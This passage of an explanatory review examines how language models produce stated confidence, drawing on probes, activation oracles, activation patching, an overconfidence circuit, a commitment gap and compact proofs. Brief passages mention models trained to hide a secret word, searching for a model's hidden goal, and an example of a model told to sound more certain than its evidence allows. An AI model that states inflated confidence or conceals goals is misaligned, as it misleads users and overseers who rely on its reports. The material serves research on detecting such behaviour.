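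Basu and colleagues also tried to make the model act on the signal. The most successful of their four methods steered the model along the average difference between hazards it had caught and hazards it had missed. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 misses but turned 4 of the 65 correct detections into misses. At a lower strength, it did no better than steering in a random direction. Another method amplified 20 features associated with hazards and changed none of the model's decisions on the hazardous cases.

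Basu and colleagues' probe predicts hazards rather than whether an answer is right, and they tested small models on a single task. Still, their results suggest that a model's stated confidence of 90 isn't necessarily well founded just because its activations contain good information about correctness, since the model may not have used that information to produce the number. They sensibly suggest using the probe as a separate monitor, which would send a case to a human when its prediction conflicts with the model's reply.

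### Tools that describe activations in words

A probe gives a single number, while an activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary language. A researcher adds the other model's activations to the oracle's own, then asks a question such as what word the other model is hiding.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested whether such a tool's confidence indicates when its answers are correct. They used models trained to keep one of 20 words secret, so they knew every correct answer. The table shows the range of results across four oracles, with 6,000 trials of each method on each oracle. Accuracy is in per cent and calibration error in percentage points.

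| Source of the confidence figure | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43 | 56–78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Agreement among 20 answers at temperature 1 | 22–43 | 6–18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of each word on the list of 20 | 53–65 | 8–13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The oracles' stated confidence was useless for judging whether an answer was right. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another was more confident on average when it was wrong. In two trials with the hidden word "blue", an oracle claimed 100 per cent confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one, but agreement among its answers was 75 per cent for the right one and 10 per cent for the wrong one.

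Scoring the listed words worked best, but it requires a list that contains the answer. Someone looking for an unknown hidden goal in a model would have neither such a list nor examples with known answers. In that case, Torrielli and colleagues recommend ranking the oracle's findings by agreement or token probability and checking the most confident ones by hand.

An archive that used an oracle to check whether a model's 90 was sincere would therefore get an answer whose own confidence was doubtful. Durán and Jongsma's regress, in which an algorithm that explains another algorithm itself needs justification, is a practical problem here. The researchers could stop the regress only because someone had planted the secret words.

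### Whether models have degrees of belief

Researchers often describe a probe's output as what the model "really believes". Keeling and Street examine this description and defend three claims about credences, or degrees of belief.

Keeling and Street's semantic claim is that scientists who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally. The sentence "the model is 75 per cent confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*" is about a film, which counts against reading it as shorthand for a fact about the next token. They also argue against reading it as shorthand for a useful number that someone has extracted from the model, because many of these scientists want honest models and so distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-calibrated person.

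Their metaphysical claim is that models may well have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. The best argument for credences is that they would explain what models can do, such as navigating a simulated space, though statistical patterns in text might explain this too. Probes provide some support by showing that activations carry information about which statements are true. But a probe would work equally well on a system that merely wanted certain things to be true, if what it wanted happened to match the facts. Even a belief-like state might be all-or-nothing, whereas credences come in degrees.

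Their epistemic claim is that even if models have credences, the usual measurements may not track them. Sampling settings affect both the confidence a model states and how often its answers agree. Token probabilities apply to tokens rather than claims, and there is no obvious way to convert them into credences in claims. Suppose a model is asked whether Fincher directed *Fight Club* and gives "Yes" a probability of 70 per cent and "probably" 12 per cent. Its credence that he did could be 70 per cent, 82 per cent or something in between.

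The archive can largely ignore this debate over whether the model believes anything. If a tested probe shows that such answers are right half the time, visitors should be cautious either way. The debate matters more for faithful confidence, because a stated figure can be faithful only if there is something in the model for it to match.

### Faithful and accurate confidence

Papers sometimes use one name for two different properties. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) introduces "epistemic calibration" as a match between a model's internal confidence and its wording, but later defines it as a match between its wording and its "actual reliability or correctness". In the paper's experiment, GPT-4 judged political statements and GPT-4o scored assertiveness. The paper reports only a weak relation between those scores and internal certainty.

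The examples below show the difference. In each one, the model states 90 per cent confidence. Its internal estimate could be, for instance, a token probability.

| | Accurate: 90 in 100 such answers are right | Inaccurate: 50 in 100 are right |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful: the internal estimate is 90 | The model learned its film history from careful guides. | The model learned it from a guide full of misprints. |
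| Unfaithful: the internal estimate is 50 | The developer found that the model gets such questions right nine times in ten, and has it write 90 on all of them. | The company told the model to sound sure of itself. |

Comparing the stated figure with the internal estimate gives the right verdict for the careful guides and the company's instruction. It misses the error in the model that learned from misprints, because both figures are 90. It also wrongly flags the developer's 90, and changing that figure to 50 would make it less accurate. Only marked answers can show which stated figures are accurate.

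The comparison also depends on which internal estimate is used. In Kim and Kang's test, token probability changed greatly when only the text before the answer changed, so the same stated confidence could count as faithful in one context and unfaithful in another. Miao and Ungar avoid this problem by using a probe trained on how often the model was right. Their correction makes stated confidence more accurate, but this shows greater faithfulness only if the probe's estimate is also the model's own.

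## How models produce the confidence they state

Three studies from 2026 examined how a model produces the confidence it states. One traced where in the network confidence forms, another searched for the components that inflate it, and the third compared stated confidence with how readily the model later stood by its answer.

### Before or after the request

Suppose a prompt contains the question about *Fight Club*, then the answer "David Fincher", then a request for a confidence rating. The model might work out its confidence from the question and answer only when it reaches the request. Or it might form a judgement as soon as the answer is complete and retrieve it when the request comes. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) call the first possibility just-in-time computation and the second cached retrieval. They tested both mainly on Gemma 3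 27B, an open model from their employer, Google.

Their tests rely on the fact that the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. At the line break after "David Fincher", the network has processed the whole answer but not the request for a rating, so any confidence signal there must have formed before the request. The researchers compared this line break with the colon at the end of the prompt, just before the model writes its rating.

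The model had to reply with one of ten confidence phrases listed in the prompt, without reasoning first. On trivia questions, its stated confidence was fairly accurate, with a calibration error of 12 percentage points and an AUROC of 0.71.

The researchers first steered the model along directions that separate high-confidence from low-confidence cases. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of about 60. At the final colon, where the model writes the rating, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token just after the line break or at the colon just before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first token. The signal appears in earlier layers at the line break than at the final colon, which fits cached retrieval.

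### Copying activations between runs

Steering shows that a position can influence the rating. To find out how much of the original confidence one position can restore, the researchers used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another:

1. Run the model on the question with its answer intact, and save the activations. Suppose it states 90 per cent confidence.
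2. Run it again with the answer corrupted. The researchers replaced the activations of the answer's tokens with averages from 100 other trials, so that nothing in the input showed whom the answer named. Confidence fell to the lowest of the ten levels.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but copy in one saved activation from the first run, at one token and one layer.
4. Measure how much of the original confidence returns.

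Restoring the activation at the line break brought back part of the confidence, with the largest effect at layer 25. Restoring the activation at the final colon brought back nearly all of it in late layers, as expected, because the network converts that activation directly into the rating. Restoring the activation at the token after the line break had no effect.

The fall in step 2 contrasts with Seo and colleagues' finding that two smaller models still stated high confidence when padding replaced the answer. The difference may come from the models or from how the answer was removed.

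Patching does not show whether the activation at the line break contains a judgement about the answer or only the answer itself, from which later layers could compute a rating. The researchers therefore swapped activations between questions. For example, if the model is sure about *Fight Club* but unsure about a silent film, one can copy the line-break activation from the silent-film run into the *Fight Club* run. Such swaps lowered confidence, and swaps in the other direction raised it. Both effects were larger than the effect of swapping activations between two questions with similar confidence.

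Kumaran and colleagues say this rules out the possibility that the line break merely carries features of the content that correlate with confidence. That seems too strong, because if the silent-film activation carried the information "obscure director", later layers might turn it into a low rating, and the swap would have the same result.

Their last experiments blocked attention, which the network uses to read information from earlier tokens. When they blocked it from the final colon to the question and answer, the rating changed in about 10 per cent of cases, no more than in a control. So the model apparently doesn't work out its confidence from scratch at the colon.

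With the original prompt, blocking attention from the final colon to the line break had no effect. The researchers suggest that the information travelled through the more than one hundred tokens in between. With a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, the same block changed about 21 per cent of ratings. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20 per cent, and this effect appeared six to eight layers earlier.

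These results are evidence that information travels from the answer to the line break and from there to the rating. But about four in five ratings stayed the same when the researchers blocked this path, so much of the information may travel by other routes. The researchers regard cached retrieval as the dominant mechanism, though not the only one, but even its dominance is hard to establish from these numbers.

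### What token probability leaves out

Even if a model has a confidence signal ready before the request, it could still be reporting only its token probability. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by predicting stated confidence from six measures of the answer's token probabilities, which together explained 10 per cent of the variance. A probe on the line-break activations at layer 40 explained 38 per cent. Another of their analyses gives about 75 per cent for the same position, so the activations explain far more than the token probabilities, though how much more depends on the method.

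They conclude that stated confidence reflects a "richer" evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Their results do show that token probability, at least as they measured it, accounts for only a small part of stated confidence, but not that the rest is an evaluation. A probe draws on thousands of activations and can use anything that helps predict the confidence rating, such as how famous the film is or how the answer is phrased.

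The extra information also did not make stated confidence better at identifying mistakes than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for stated confidence. If the 28 percentage points of additional variance came from an accurate assessment of the answer, one might have expected stated confidence to have the higher AUROC.

### Putting the right answer in the model's mouth

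*Wired for Overconfidence* starts from cases in which a model states high confidence in a wrong answer. It studies two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, on three sets of factual questions. Each model answers a question, then rates its confidence in a separate reply with a whole number from 0 to 99.

The researchers call their main design truth injection. Suppose a model says that Quentin Tarantino directed *Fight Club* and rates its confidence at 90. They replace "Quentin Tarantino" with "David Fincher", leave every other word unchanged, and have the model rate the answer again. If the rating tracked correctness, it should rise. It rose in some cases, hardly changed in some, and fell sharply in others.

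The search for the source of overconfidence covered only the cases where overconfidence fell. In these cases, the model rated its own wrong answer well above the right one. The wrong answer may have been more familiar to the model because the model had produced it.

A rating can be any of a hundred numbers, so the researchers needed one quantity to trace through the network. They used the average raw score the model gives to a set of high ratings (70 to 99) minus the average for a set of low ones (0 to 30). When truth injection changed this difference, it usually changed the stated confidence too, with correlations of 0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama.

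They then used a version of integrated gradients to score the connections between parts of the network instead of the words in the input. The path ran from one prompt to the other, between the wrong answer and the right one. In Qwen, the 3,000 highest-scoring connections, out of 527,743, reproduced most of the difference between the prompts. Removing the top 3,000 from either model reduced its preference for high ratings by 74 to 79 per cent.

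The most important components were mainly in the middle and late layers. Eight of Qwen's top ten on PopQA were also in the top ten on both other datasets, so the circuit isn't specific to one kind of question. It shared only about three of its top ten components with a circuit the researchers traced for retrieving the answer. This fits Miao and Ungar's finding that stated confidence and correctness have largely separate signals.

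The answer swaps in the same paper showed that a plausible wrong answer moved a small model's confidence about as much as the right one did. The circuit therefore seems to respond mainly to whether the answer is the one the model gave, and little to whether it is true.

But this is partly a result of how the researchers chose their cases. When they ran the same search on cases where the right answer *raised* confidence, they found a different circuit, and the two circuits' top ten components did not overlap. So the network also contains components that sometimes favour the right answer. The paper therefore describes the inflating circuit as only part of how a model arrives at its confidence.

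### When a better calibration score says little

To test whether they could use the circuit to correct overconfidence, the researchers altered its top ten components while the model rated its answers. Mean ablation replaces each component's output with its average over prompts containing the injected right answer. Steering subtracts a multiple of the average difference between the original and the injected prompts. The table shows some results for Llama on PopQA, with calibration error in percentage points.

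| Intervention | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 | 0.495 |
| Steering, strength 0.5 | 6.3 | 0.146 |
| Steering, strength 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.161 |
| Steering, strength 0.8 | 3.1 | 0.163 |
| Mean ablation | 1.8 | 0.161 |

The ablated model might be no better than a constant forecaster, even though its calibration error fell from 57 points to 1.8. A model that gets 20 per cent of its answers right and states 20 per cent confidence every time has a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which is almost exactly the Brier score after mean ablation.

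Whether the ablated ratings help distinguish right answers from wrong ones depends on Llama's accuracy. Because the calibration error is so small, a Brier score of 0.161 implies that at least about 20 per cent of the answers are right. If the true figure is 20 per cent, the resolution in Murphy's split is about zero, and the ratings do not indicate which answers are right. If it is 30 per cent, the uncertainty term is 0.21 and the resolution is about 0.05, which would be useful.

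The rest of the table favours the first possibility. The interventions affect only the ratings, so the answers and their accuracy are the same in every row. Steering at strength 0.5 gives a larger calibration error than mean ablation but a lower Brier score, so its ratings almost certainly separate right from wrong answers better. Stronger steering raises the Brier score back to about 0.16, roughly the same as under mean ablation. One would expect this if the stronger interventions all made the model give nearly the same low rating to every answer.

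If so, much of the improvement comes from replacing a default of about 77 per cent with one of about 20. Almost any change that lowers confidence will improve calibration on questions the model usually gets wrong. On MMLU, where Llama's initial calibration error was only 17.1 points, mean ablation reduced it to 16.6 and made the Brier score slightly worse.

The paper also compares the interventions with four standard methods for correcting stated confidence after the model has written it. The researchers fitted these methods to half of the marked answers and tested them on the other half. In all four comparisons of model and dataset, the best correction method had a lower calibration error than the best intervention. On PopQA, using a simple S-shaped curve to convert stated confidence to corrected confidence reduced Llama's error to 0.8 points. The researchers present their interventions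 as a complement to such methods, and as further evidence that the circuit affects confidence. The results support that causal claim, but are much weaker evidence that the circuit specifically makes the model sure of its mistakes.

### Standing by an answer

If a model's confidence depends on whether an answer is its own, that confidence may reflect how committed the model is to the answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this with a design borrowed from experiments in which rats made a choice, then decided whether to wait for the reward or give up and start again.

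In the first stage, a model answers a question and rates its confidence, with no hint that a second stage will follow. In the second, it sees its answer again and either commits to it, which sends the answer to a fictitious user, or abstains, which changes the reply to "I don't know". A rating of 90 for the answer "David Fincher" can then be compared with whether the answer was right and whether the model committed to it.

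Kumaran measures the difference with what he calls the decision-truth gap:

gap = AUROC for commitment − AUROC for correctness.

Here the AUROC for commitment is the probability that an answer the model commits to has a higher rating than one it withdraws. A gap of zero means confidence predicts both outcomes equally well.

The table gives results for Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B, which answered two sets of multiple-choice questions without written reasoning. Token probability here is the probability of the chosen option, adjusted using a separate set of graded questions.

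| Signal | AUROC for correctness | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in words | 0.53–0.65 | +0.13 |
| Confidence from 0 to 100 | 0.51–0.68 | +0.20 |
| Token probability | 0.62–0.80 | +0.02 |

Stated confidence predicted the model's later decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, while token probability predicted the two about equally well. Kumaran found a similar gap for stated confidence in reasoning models, including Gemini Flash 3 and Kimi K2. The gap was positive in 15 of 16 model-dataset combinations, with a median of +0.16. The pattern also persisted when the second prompt was reworded to remove a warning against wrong answers.

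### How an honest estimate can produce the same gap

A positive gap alone doesn't show that stated confidence reflects anything besides an estimate of correctness. Suppose Model B from the trivia example, which was perfectly calibrated, commits to every answer it rated 90 and withdraws every answer it rated 40. Its confidence then predicts commitment perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but its AUROC for correctness is still 0.79. The gap of 0.21 is larger than most of those Kumaran found, even though the model's confidence only estimates correctness.

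The reason is that the model's decision depends on its confidence, while the correctness of an answer also depends on facts that no estimate captures fully. Kumaran recognises this problem and sets out two accounts of stated confidence:

- In the first, stated confidence is a noisy estimate of correctness, and the model abstains when it falls below a threshold.
- In the second, stated confidence also contains a component that has nothing to do with correctness but helps determine whether the model commits.

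To tell them apart, he removed the part of stated confidence that token probability predicts and studied the remainder, called the residual. Suppose the model typically states 70 per cent confidence for answers with a given token probability, but states 90 for one such answer and 50 for another. The residuals are +20 and −20. If answers with positive residuals are more often right, stated confidence contains information about correctness that token probability lacks.

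In the four models without written reasoning, stated confidence apparently added no information about correctness beyond what token probability provided. After Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability predicts, the remainder predicted correctness with a median AUROC of 0.49, about chance, but still predicted commitment with a median of 0.64. When Kumaran instead removed from token probability the part that stated confidence predicts, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and commitment (0.63).

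Kumaran argues that on the first account the residual should be noise and predict neither outcome, so the results favour the second. But this doesn't follow from the first account as he describes it. If the model abstains whenever its stated confidence is too low, noise in that confidence affects whether it abstains. With a threshold of 60, the model in the example would commit to the answer it rated 90 and withdraw the one it rated 50, only because of noise. The residual would then predict the decision perfectly without predicting correctness, the pattern that is supposed to count against the first account.

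Chance variation in the model's first rating can't explain its later decision, because in the second stage the model sees its answer but not that rating. Whatever produces the residual must therefore affect the model both times. It might be a readiness to commit, or a systematic mistake in judging correctness that the model then relies on to decide. For example, familiar names might make wrong answers look right. The residual analysis can't distinguish these explanations, but in either case the residual doesn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones.

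That conclusion also depends on how well token probability measures the evidence for an answer. In reasoning models it was often a poor measure, and stated confidence had a higher AUROC for correctness than token probability in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare them. Stated confidence may therefore give a user of such a model information that token probability does not.

### The decision before the question

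Kumaran also probed Gemma 4 31B's internal activations just after its answer, before the prompt about committing or abstaining. One probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the AUROCs were 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness. So most of the information about the decision appears once the model has produced an answer.

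The gap between 0.94 and 0.66 is less surprising given what is being predicted in each case. The model makes its later decision using the same weights and much the same text, so its activations could in principle predict that decision almost perfectly. Whether Fincher directed the film is a fact about the world, so the activations can reflect it only as well as training has allowed.

A steering experiment gives more direct evidence of a link. Kumaran took the direction in the activations associated with stated confidence and removed the component it shared with token probability. Steering the model along the remaining direction towards low confidence made it abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model seldom abstained anyway. Something specific to stated confidence can therefore influence whether the model abstains, but the token-probability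 direction also had an influence after the shared component was removed.

He didn't attempt this in Gemma 3 27B because the two directions were too similar to separate, with a cosine of about 0.80 at the layer that best predicted the decision. This similarity is surprising because token probability had explained only 10 per cent of the variance in the same model's stated confidence. The earlier study used free-form trivia answers and the later one used multiple-choice options, so the relation between the two signals may depend heavily on the task.

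### Whether the findings conflict

The experiments are largely compatible. Kumaran and colleagues describe where confidence forms and how it reaches the end of the prompt. The circuit in *Wired for Overconfidence* acts at the end of the prompt, so it could turn the retrieved signal into a number and bias that number upwards. Kumaran and colleagues also report that the signal formed after the answer affects whether the model stands by that answer. Nobody has shown all of this in a single model.

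The studies disagree about what the signal means. The first calls it sophisticated self-evaluation, the second finds a mechanism largely insensitive to correctness, and the third interprets the signal as readiness to commit. The first study uses "self-evaluation" for whatever token probability doesn't explain. The third study examined a remainder of the same kind and found that it didn't predict correctness. If that result also holds for free-form trivia, the first study's interpretation is too generous, although its account of where confidence forms could still be right.

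It helps to think of a stated figure *s* as a sum:

s = b + t + d,

where *b* is a default that is the same for every answer, *t* rises with the chance that the answer is right, and *d* covers everything else that varies between answers, such as readiness to commit. Real networks don't add up confidence so neatly, but the equation shows why the source matters. Suppose a model states 90 per cent for both *Fight Club* and an obscure silent film:

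| Question | Default (b) | Tracks correctness (t) | Other influences (d) | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fight Club* | 30 | 55 | 5 | 90 |
| Silent film | 30 | 20 | 40 | 90 |

The default is the easiest part to correct, because a developer with marked answers can subtract 30 from every figure, much as with Model C. This kind of bias seems common in small models. According to Cacioli, instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time when a prompt only asks for a percentage.

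Subtracting 30 doesn't help with the silent film, which still gets the same figure as *Fight Club*. To correct for *d*, the developer needs another signal that distinguishes the two answers, such as token probability or a probe. She also needs answers marked right or wrong to learn how much weight to give that signal.

Genuine self-evaluation would belong in *t*. It would be most valuable if it picked up signs of error that token probability misses, because the stated figure could then inform even a user who has the model's probabilities. This can be tested by checking whether adding stated confidence to token probability improves predictions of correctness. In Kumaran's models without written reasoning, the verbal measures uniquely accounted for a median of only 2 per cent of the explained variance in correctness.

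### What commitment is worth to a user

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* offers some independent support for the commitment interpretation. It compares a model's confidence in its own answer with its confidence in the same answer when a user appears to have supplied it. Across six open models, confidence in the model's own answers was up to 26 per cent higher. Since the answer is the same in both cases, its correctness can't explain the difference. Models were less overconfident when their answers were presented as the user's.

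If a model's stated confidence and its commitment to an answer share a source, asking "Are you sure?" is a weaker check than it seems. A visitor to the film archive who sees "David Fincher, 90 per cent confident" may ask the model to reconsider, and be reassured when it stands by its answer. But the signal behind the 90 may also be what makes the model stand firm, in which case its second response is not independent evidence for the first.

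When a model keeps an answer rather than abstaining, that is still some evidence that the answer is right. In Kumaran's experiments, every model abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones on every dataset, by about 3 to 22 percentage points for the models without written reasoning. A reliabilist could therefore accept a confidence figure that comes entirely from the model's readiness to commit to an answer, provided that answers with that figure are right as often as it implies.

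An evidentialist would probably be more troubled to learn where the 90 came from. Someone who trusted it as an assessment of the evidence about Fincher loses that reason if it mainly reflects the model's tendency to favor its own answer. She could still rely on the archive's test results, which don't depend on what the number represents.

For a default, the two would probably agree that the figure tells the visitor nothing about this answer beyond the model's general success rate.

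### How far the results extend

The studies differ in ways that make their results hard to combine:

| Study | Models examined internally | Main type of question | Form of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B, Magistral Small 24B, Qwen 2.5 7B | Free-form trivia | One of ten phrases |
| *Wired for Overconfidence* | Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, Llama 3.2 3B | Free-form facts, some multiple choice | Number from 0 to 99 |
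| Kumaran | Gemma 4 31B, Gemma 3 27B | Multiple choice | Phrases and numbers |

Model size may matter especially for the inflating circuit. A 3-billion-parameter model that gets most questions wrong has little information about which of its answers are right, so a large default could dominate its ratings. Gemma 3 27B used both high and low ratings reasonably often, and its confidence tracked correctness fairly well on trivia.

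Each group repeated some of its own work. Kumaran and colleagues found that the line break played the same role in Qwen2.5 7B, on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, and with a numerical scale. The results for Magistral, a reasoning model, were similar except that disrupting the line break alone had little effect, apparently because the written reasoning also carried the information. The researchers who studied the inflating circuit found a similar set of late components in Qwen2.5 7B. Steering reduced its calibration error on PopQA from 64.7 to 6.8 points, but they don't report a Brier score for this model, so the improvement might again come largely from a lower default.

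*DualStake* (2026) reports a related experiment on research agents built on Qwen2.5 7B, which rate the evidence they have retrieved before they rate their final answer. It compares patching in the average activation from correctly answered cases with patching in an activation from a randomly chosen case. The average activation generally shifted the final rating more, particularly in the middle layers of the instruction-tuned model. The effect was weaker and less uniform in the base model. The paper concludes that the earlier rating influences the later one substantially but not in every case.

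No independent group appears to have repeated any of the three studies' internal experiments on a larger model. The first and third studies share a lead author, so the third isn't an independent check on the first. The behavioural evidence for the commitment gap extends to models with 235 billion parameters and to several that reason at length before answering. It isn't known whether the gap in those models comes from the same kind of internal signal as in Gemma.

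## When knowledge of the mechanism supports claims about untested cases

More Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the software fault that destroyed the first Ariane 5, because the older rocket's horizontal velocity stayed within the software's limit. But an engineer who knew that limit and the new rocket's flight path could have predicted the failure before launch.

Like the Ariane 4 flights, a calibration record is evidence only about cases similar to those tested. If the film archive knew how its model worked, it might be able to draw conclusions about untested questions. Researchers have used knowledge of mechanisms to predict particular errors and to prove that a model's accuracy is at least a certain level.

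### How a model recognises a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied why chat models answer some questions and decline others, mainly using Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a set of thousands. Ideally, each feature represents something a person can recognise.

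The researchers asked the model about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They looked for features that were active on one group but not the other. One was active on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the altered titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

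Amplifying the "unknown" feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse nearly every question about unknown names. It also made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Amplifying the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in larger models.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced a similar circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They describe it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread:

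1. Any conversation with a user activates "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default.
2. A person's name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the name is familiar, as with Michael Jordan, features for that person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features.
4. These suppress the features from the first two steps, and the model answers.

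The name "Michael Batkin" doesn't trigger step 3, so the model apologises when asked which sport he plays. When the researchers activated the "known" features anyway, the model named a seemingly random sport. It sometimes expressed uncertainty when asked about Michael Jordan with those features suppressed.

Not every intervention worked. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues infer that they have found only part of the mechanism.

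### Familiar names and unfamiliar facts

In this circuit, a familiar name can switch off the refusal even when the model doesn't know the answer. The archive's model might decline to answer a question about an invented film but confidently make up the name of the second assistant editor on *Fight Club*.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and it named a famous one that he didn't write. When they asked for one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined. Several of the "known" features from the Michael Jordan question were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and suppressing them enough made the model decline that question too.

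This is good evidence about the cause of one error, but weaker evidence that the circuit can be used to predict errors, because the researchers looked for the cause after seeing the mistake. Ferrando and colleagues tested a different prediction on new cases. They expected titles of songs released after the models' training data ended to activate the "unknown" features more and the "known" features less. This held for 283 titles, although some may have overlapped with the training data.

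A more useful test for the archive would be to use the features to predict which of many obscure questions about famous films the model will answer wrongly, and then mark its answers. The Karpathy example and the song titles can't replace this test. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) also points out that models invent facts about entities they recognise, and suggests that these errors are harder to detect than errors about entities they don't recognise.

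Besides familiarity, Ferrando and colleagues found another relevant signal, a feature active just before the answer that separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on reports of undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. So the circuit gives a reason to expect more errors on obscure questions about famous films, but not to expect every such answer to be wrong.

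It's also uncertain how far the prediction applies to a stated confidence of 90. When the researchers asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a given film, song or player, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Amplifying the "known" feature made it lean slightly further towards "yes". Familiarity may well raise numerical confidence too, but the circuits that produce the numbers could use other components.

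### Checking the mechanism on each new question

A researcher can check whether a mechanism found on old questions also operates on a new one. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, developed a way to do this and used it to predict errors.

One of their tasks is to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". When a model does this well, part of its activations encodes whether the right name came first or second. The check has four steps:

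1. Find the part of the activations that carries this signal, using sentences the model completes correctly.
2. Run the model on a new sentence and save that part.
3. Copy it into runs on several of the old sentences. If the right name came first in the new sentence, the model should now give the first name in each old one.
4. Count how often it does. A high share suggests that the model has used the same mechanism on the new sentence and completed it correctly.

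Working mainly with Llama 3 8B, the researchers compared this check with token probability and with a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt. They then changed the questions in ways that should not affect the answers. The table gives the AUROC for predicting correctness before and after some of these changes.

| Task and change | Probe | Token probability | Mechanism check |
|---|---|---|---|
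| Completing sentences, names from another language | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| Judging whether a price is in a range, new currency | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.793 → 0.631 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| MMLU exam questions, distracting text added | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.785 → 0.810 |

The mechanism check did best in eight of ten changed settings. When the researchers rephrased the sentences in the first task, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.444, which is no better than guessing. These results are good evidence that knowing the mechanism can help predict errors on questions unlike those already tested.

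The advantage was smaller on MMLU, where the researchers knew little about how the model finds the answer beyond the multiple-choice format. Some signals in early layers strongly influenced the output but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly even when it goes on to give a wrong answer.

The result of this check, like a probe's score, would need its own calibration test before the archive could treat it as a confidence of 90 or 60.

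### From a mechanism to a proof

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with very small transformers, the type of network used in language models. Each receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest.

The researchers trained 151 of these models and found that they all work in much the same way. The model attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the number with the most attention to the output. Given 12, 7, 50 and 49, it attends mostly to 50 and outputs 50.

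The proof has two parts. One is a program that calculates a number from the model's weights. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number can't be higher than the model's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular model therefore proves a lower bound on its accuracy.

The simplest such program runs the model on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million, and counts the right answers, which requires no knowledge of the mechanism. A faster program uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. Mixing 12 and 7 can't push the model further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone. So if the model is right on every sequence ending in 49 that uses only 50, 49 and 12, or only 50, 49 and 7, it must also be right on 12, 7, 50, 49. The program also allows for the worst order of the other numbers, which leaves far fewer cases to check.

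An even faster program treats all sufficiently small numbers alike and assumes the most misleading one is present. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

| Method | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

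The guarantees get weaker because a proof has to cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. If ten small unexplained effects can each shift a score by 1 in either direction, the proof must allow for a shift of 10, although independent random effects would typically add up to only about 3. Better understanding can make the guarantees stronger. The third method uses the fact that some parts of the calculation barely vary with certain inputs. Without using that fact, it guarantees only 34.9 per cent accuracy for about the same amount of computation.

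A mistaken explanation can weaken the bound or lengthen the proof, but it can't produce a false guarantee, because the program must return a valid bound for any weights. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used this to test rival explanations of networks that compute the result of performing one shuffle of five objects after another. Two earlier papers had explained such networks differently, and neither explanation gave a useful bound. The new paper's explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks, and computing the bound was three times as fast as trying every input.

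### The size of model that proofs can reach

Someone had to write these proofs by hand for each kind of task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this using a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but describes several layers with one set of features. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gave meaningful bounds within single layers of one type, but not for the whole model.

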